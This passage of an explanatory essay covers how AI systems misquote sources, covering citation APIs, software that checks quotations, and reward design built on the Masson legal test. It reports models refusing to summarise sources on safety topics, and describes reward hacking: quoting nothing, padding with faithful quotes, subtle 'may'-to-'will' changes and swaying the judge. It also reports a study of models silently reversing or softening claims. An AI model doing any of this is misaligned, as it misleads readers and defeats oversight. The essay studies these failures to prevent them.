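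Copying whole sentences prevents some misleading cuts. A pointer to the parents' complaint about swimming would return "Some parents say that the school has given up on swimming", which keeps the attribution. But copying whole sentences would not help with the preacher, because the quoted sentence about living in a mansion was already complete.

The guarantee also covers only the copied passage. Claude's prose may contain quotation marks, and the model generates the words inside them just as it generates the rest of the prose. A careful application would show readers the copied text as the quotation and treat the prose as paraphrase. It should also allow for missing citations. In its advice on extracting data from documents, Anthropic warns that the service does not guarantee a citation for each value.

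Search tools from OpenAI and Google give developers less information. According to OpenAI's *Web search*, a citation contains the source's web address and title and marks where the model's answer used the source. The documentation describes no field for the source's own words. Google likewise returns a link and two numbers marking the start and end of the sentence in Gemini's answer that the link supports.

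Google's sample code copies a sentence from Gemini's answer and prints it in quotation marks under the source link, with the label "Cited text", which makes it easy to mistake for a quotation from the source. In the example, "Spain won Euro 2024, defeating England 2-1 in the final." appears this way under a link to Al Jazeera. A developer who showed this output to users would be presenting Gemini's words as Al Jazeera's, even if the facts were right.

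### Checking the finished answer

The remaining method is to have a program check every quotation in the finished answer and allow quotation marks only around text that matches the source. This covers the model's own prose as well as any passages that software has copied. The program can guarantee a match for every quotation it recognises, provided it searches the right text.

The program has three options when a quotation fails:

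- If the quotation resembles a passage in the source, the program can replace it with the exact words.
- If the new wording is a fair restatement, the program can remove the quotation marks and turn the sentence into a paraphrase.
- If nothing in the source corresponds to the quotation, the program should delete the sentence or send it back to the model.

Removing the quotation marks is safe only after someone has checked the meaning against the source. It would repair "We may shut the pool next spring", because the head did say that the school might close it. But without the marks, "We will close the pool next spring" would still turn a possibility into a decision, and an invented remark about swimming never being a priority would still be false.

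Replacing the words is usually better when the source is a written text, since the reader then gets the source's exact wording. The program also has to check that the surrounding claim fits the restored quotation. If the claim is that closure is certain but the quotation contains "may", the claim has to change too.

The check should come after all editing, or it will miss changes like those AI made to Steven Rosenbaum's quotations. Alternatively, software can replace each verified quotation with a label before a model edits the prose, and put the original words back afterwards.

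### A reward based on the legal test

Developers could also try to train models with the *Masson* test itself. The simplest reward would be

R = 1 − m

where m is the share of an answer's quotations that a model judge considers materially misleading. Reinforcement learning favours whatever raises the reward, including behaviour that the developer never wanted. A model could exploit this formula in several ways, as these invented answers about the head's letter show.

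| Exploit | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Quoting nothing | The answer says that the pool might close and gets full marks because m is zero. | When the question calls for a quotation, score a missing one below a faithful one. |
| Very short quotations | The head discussed "the pool". | Give credit only if the exact wording tells the reader something. |
| Safe but irrelevant quotations | Asked what repairs might cost, the model quotes "lessons will go on until we decide". | Score whether the quotation helps to answer the question. |
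| Padding | One fabricated quotation among 19 faithful ones still earns 0.95. | Subtract a fixed amount for each misquotation instead of averaging. |

A minimum length is a crude remedy for short quotations. GopherCite set one, and FullCite accepted only quotations of 20 to 512 characters. FullCite's minimum would rule out "savage pay cuts", the phrase that showed Sharon Graham's anger most clearly. It would also encourage a model to add harmless words to reach the limit. A better test is whether readers would lose anything if the quotation were paraphrased.

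A lenient judge is harder to guard against. Suppose the reward gives v points for a faithful quotation and b extra points for an altered one, perhaps because it makes the answer sound more decisive. The judge catches a share r of altered quotations and wrongly flags a share f of faithful ones, and each flag costs k points. The expected rewards are

faithful quotation: v − fk

altered quotation: v + b − rk

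no quotation: 0

If r is greater than f, a faithful quotation earns the most only when the penalty k is between b/(r − f) and v/f. With v = 0.3, b = 0.2, f = 0.1 and a judge that catches 60% of altered quotations (r = 0.6), any penalty between 0.4 and 3 works. But the same judge may catch only 15% of subtle changes, such as "may" becoming "will". No penalty works for these, because it would have to exceed 4 for a faithful quotation to earn more than a subtly altered one, and above 3 a faithful quotation earns less than no quotation. With a penalty of 2, the model would learn to avoid obvious distortions and make subtle ones.

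The model might also learn to influence the judge, for example by introducing each misquotation with a claim that it is exact. The developer can hide most of the answer from the judge, but the judge needs to see the sentence that introduces the quotation because it affects what the quotation means.

A string search solves much of this problem. It catches nearly every change of wording in a written source, however subtle, and the model's assurances can't affect it. The judge then only has to decide whether an exact quotation is relevant and keeps the necessary context. For that, it should be given the restored passage, which GopherCite's reward model never received. People should also grade a sample of answers during training, because a rising reward could mean that the quotations are improving or that the model is exploiting the judge's weaknesses.

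### Exact words or preserved meaning

A reward for exact wording can be used with any written source available to the model, including statutes, news articles and interview transcripts. It takes little compute, and it never teaches the model that a close paraphrase is acceptable inside quotation marks. However, it gives the same score to a revealing quotation, a pointless one and one that omits a crucial condition, so it needs a second score for relevance and context.

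Rewarding a model for preserving meaning suits paraphrases, summaries and translations, where different words are expected. It could also help with a speech that survives only in someone's notes, although the model should then paraphrase the speech rather than reconstruct a quotation.

When a model quotes from text, rewarding it for preserving meaning would give it the leeway that Justice Kennedy allowed interviewers working from notes, which a model with access to the text does not need. In court, a judge applies the *Masson* test after publication to a few disputed passages, whereas a model in training would meet it thousands of times. If training did not penalize harmless changes, the model would have no incentive to avoid them, and it often could not reliably tell them from harmful ones.

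In training, materiality is best used to set the size of the penalty. A fabricated confession should receive a larger penalty than a misplaced synonym, but both should score below an exact quotation.

### When safety training changes what a source said

Training for other purposes can make models quote less accurately. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, tested whether models report a source less faithfully when they have learned to treat its claims as false or harmful. They wrote 940 pairs of documents on topics including health, social bias, mathematics and politics, and presented each document as the findings of a large study. The two documents in a pair used the same template, but one made a claim models usually accept and the other made a conflicting claim.

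The researchers asked 22 model versions from eight families to summarise the documents. A model judge counted a summary as faithful if it reported the claim unchanged, with or without a separate disclaimer. The main measure was the gap between the rates of faithful summaries for the accepted and the conflicting claims. It ranged from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points across the models.

In Tulu 3 70B, an open model whose developers published its intermediate versions, the gap grew from 4.2 points after fine-tuning to 31.2 points after DPO, the preference method that Quote-Tuning also uses. On conflicting documents about safety topics, the share of faithful summaries fell from 90.9% to 36.3%, while the share that silently reversed the source's claim rose from 6.2% to 46.9%.

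Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, but mostly because of refusals. On the safety topics, it refused 46.6% of the time and silently reversed the claim in only 1.3% of cases. The study counts both as failures, so the gap doesn't measure how often the model misquotes. A refusal is unhelpful, but it doesn't give readers a false idea of what the source said.

One test was closer to quotation because models had to reproduce a document's conclusion almost word for word. Most open models had smaller gaps on this task than on the others, as one would expect. Claude Sonnet's gap grew to 45.4 points, though this figure also includes refusals.

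The evidence on causes is mixed. When Zahraei and colleagues trained their own models without safety data, the overall gap after DPO fell only from 21.8 to 20.2 points. Faithfulness improved by 7.5 points on safety topics but got slightly worse on factual and mathematical ones. The team suspects that the comparisons used in DPO teach models to avoid repeating false claims. Yet the reward model they examined still scored the faithful answer higher in 78.6% of pairs on safety topics, compared with 97.4% on matters of opinion.

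Changing the preference pairs helped more. The researchers made a faithful summary of a conflicting document the preferred answer in each pair, then repeated the DPO stage, and the gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points.

Prompting models to be faithful was less dependable. It improved most of the fifteen tested but made five worse, including Gemma 3 12B. Without the prompt, Gemma often reported a claim accurately and added a separate disclaimer. With the prompt, which ruled out adding its own knowledge or opinion, its rate of faithful summaries on one group of safety topics fell by 26.3 points.

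These documents were artificial, and models distorted real ones less severely. When seven models summarised 328 genuine posts containing health misinformation, they silently reversed the claim in only 2 of 4,592 responses and more often softened it. Softening can still be a serious error in a quotation. If a salesman writes that his tea "cures" cancer and a model quotes him as saying it "may help", readers will think him more cautious than he was, and a reporter investigating him will lose the evidence.

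Having software copy the salesman's sentence would prevent the model from changing the wording, but the model could still leave the sentence out. Developers who use preference training should include comparisons in which the preferred answer quotes the salesman exactly and then explains, outside the quotation marks, that tea does not cure cancer.
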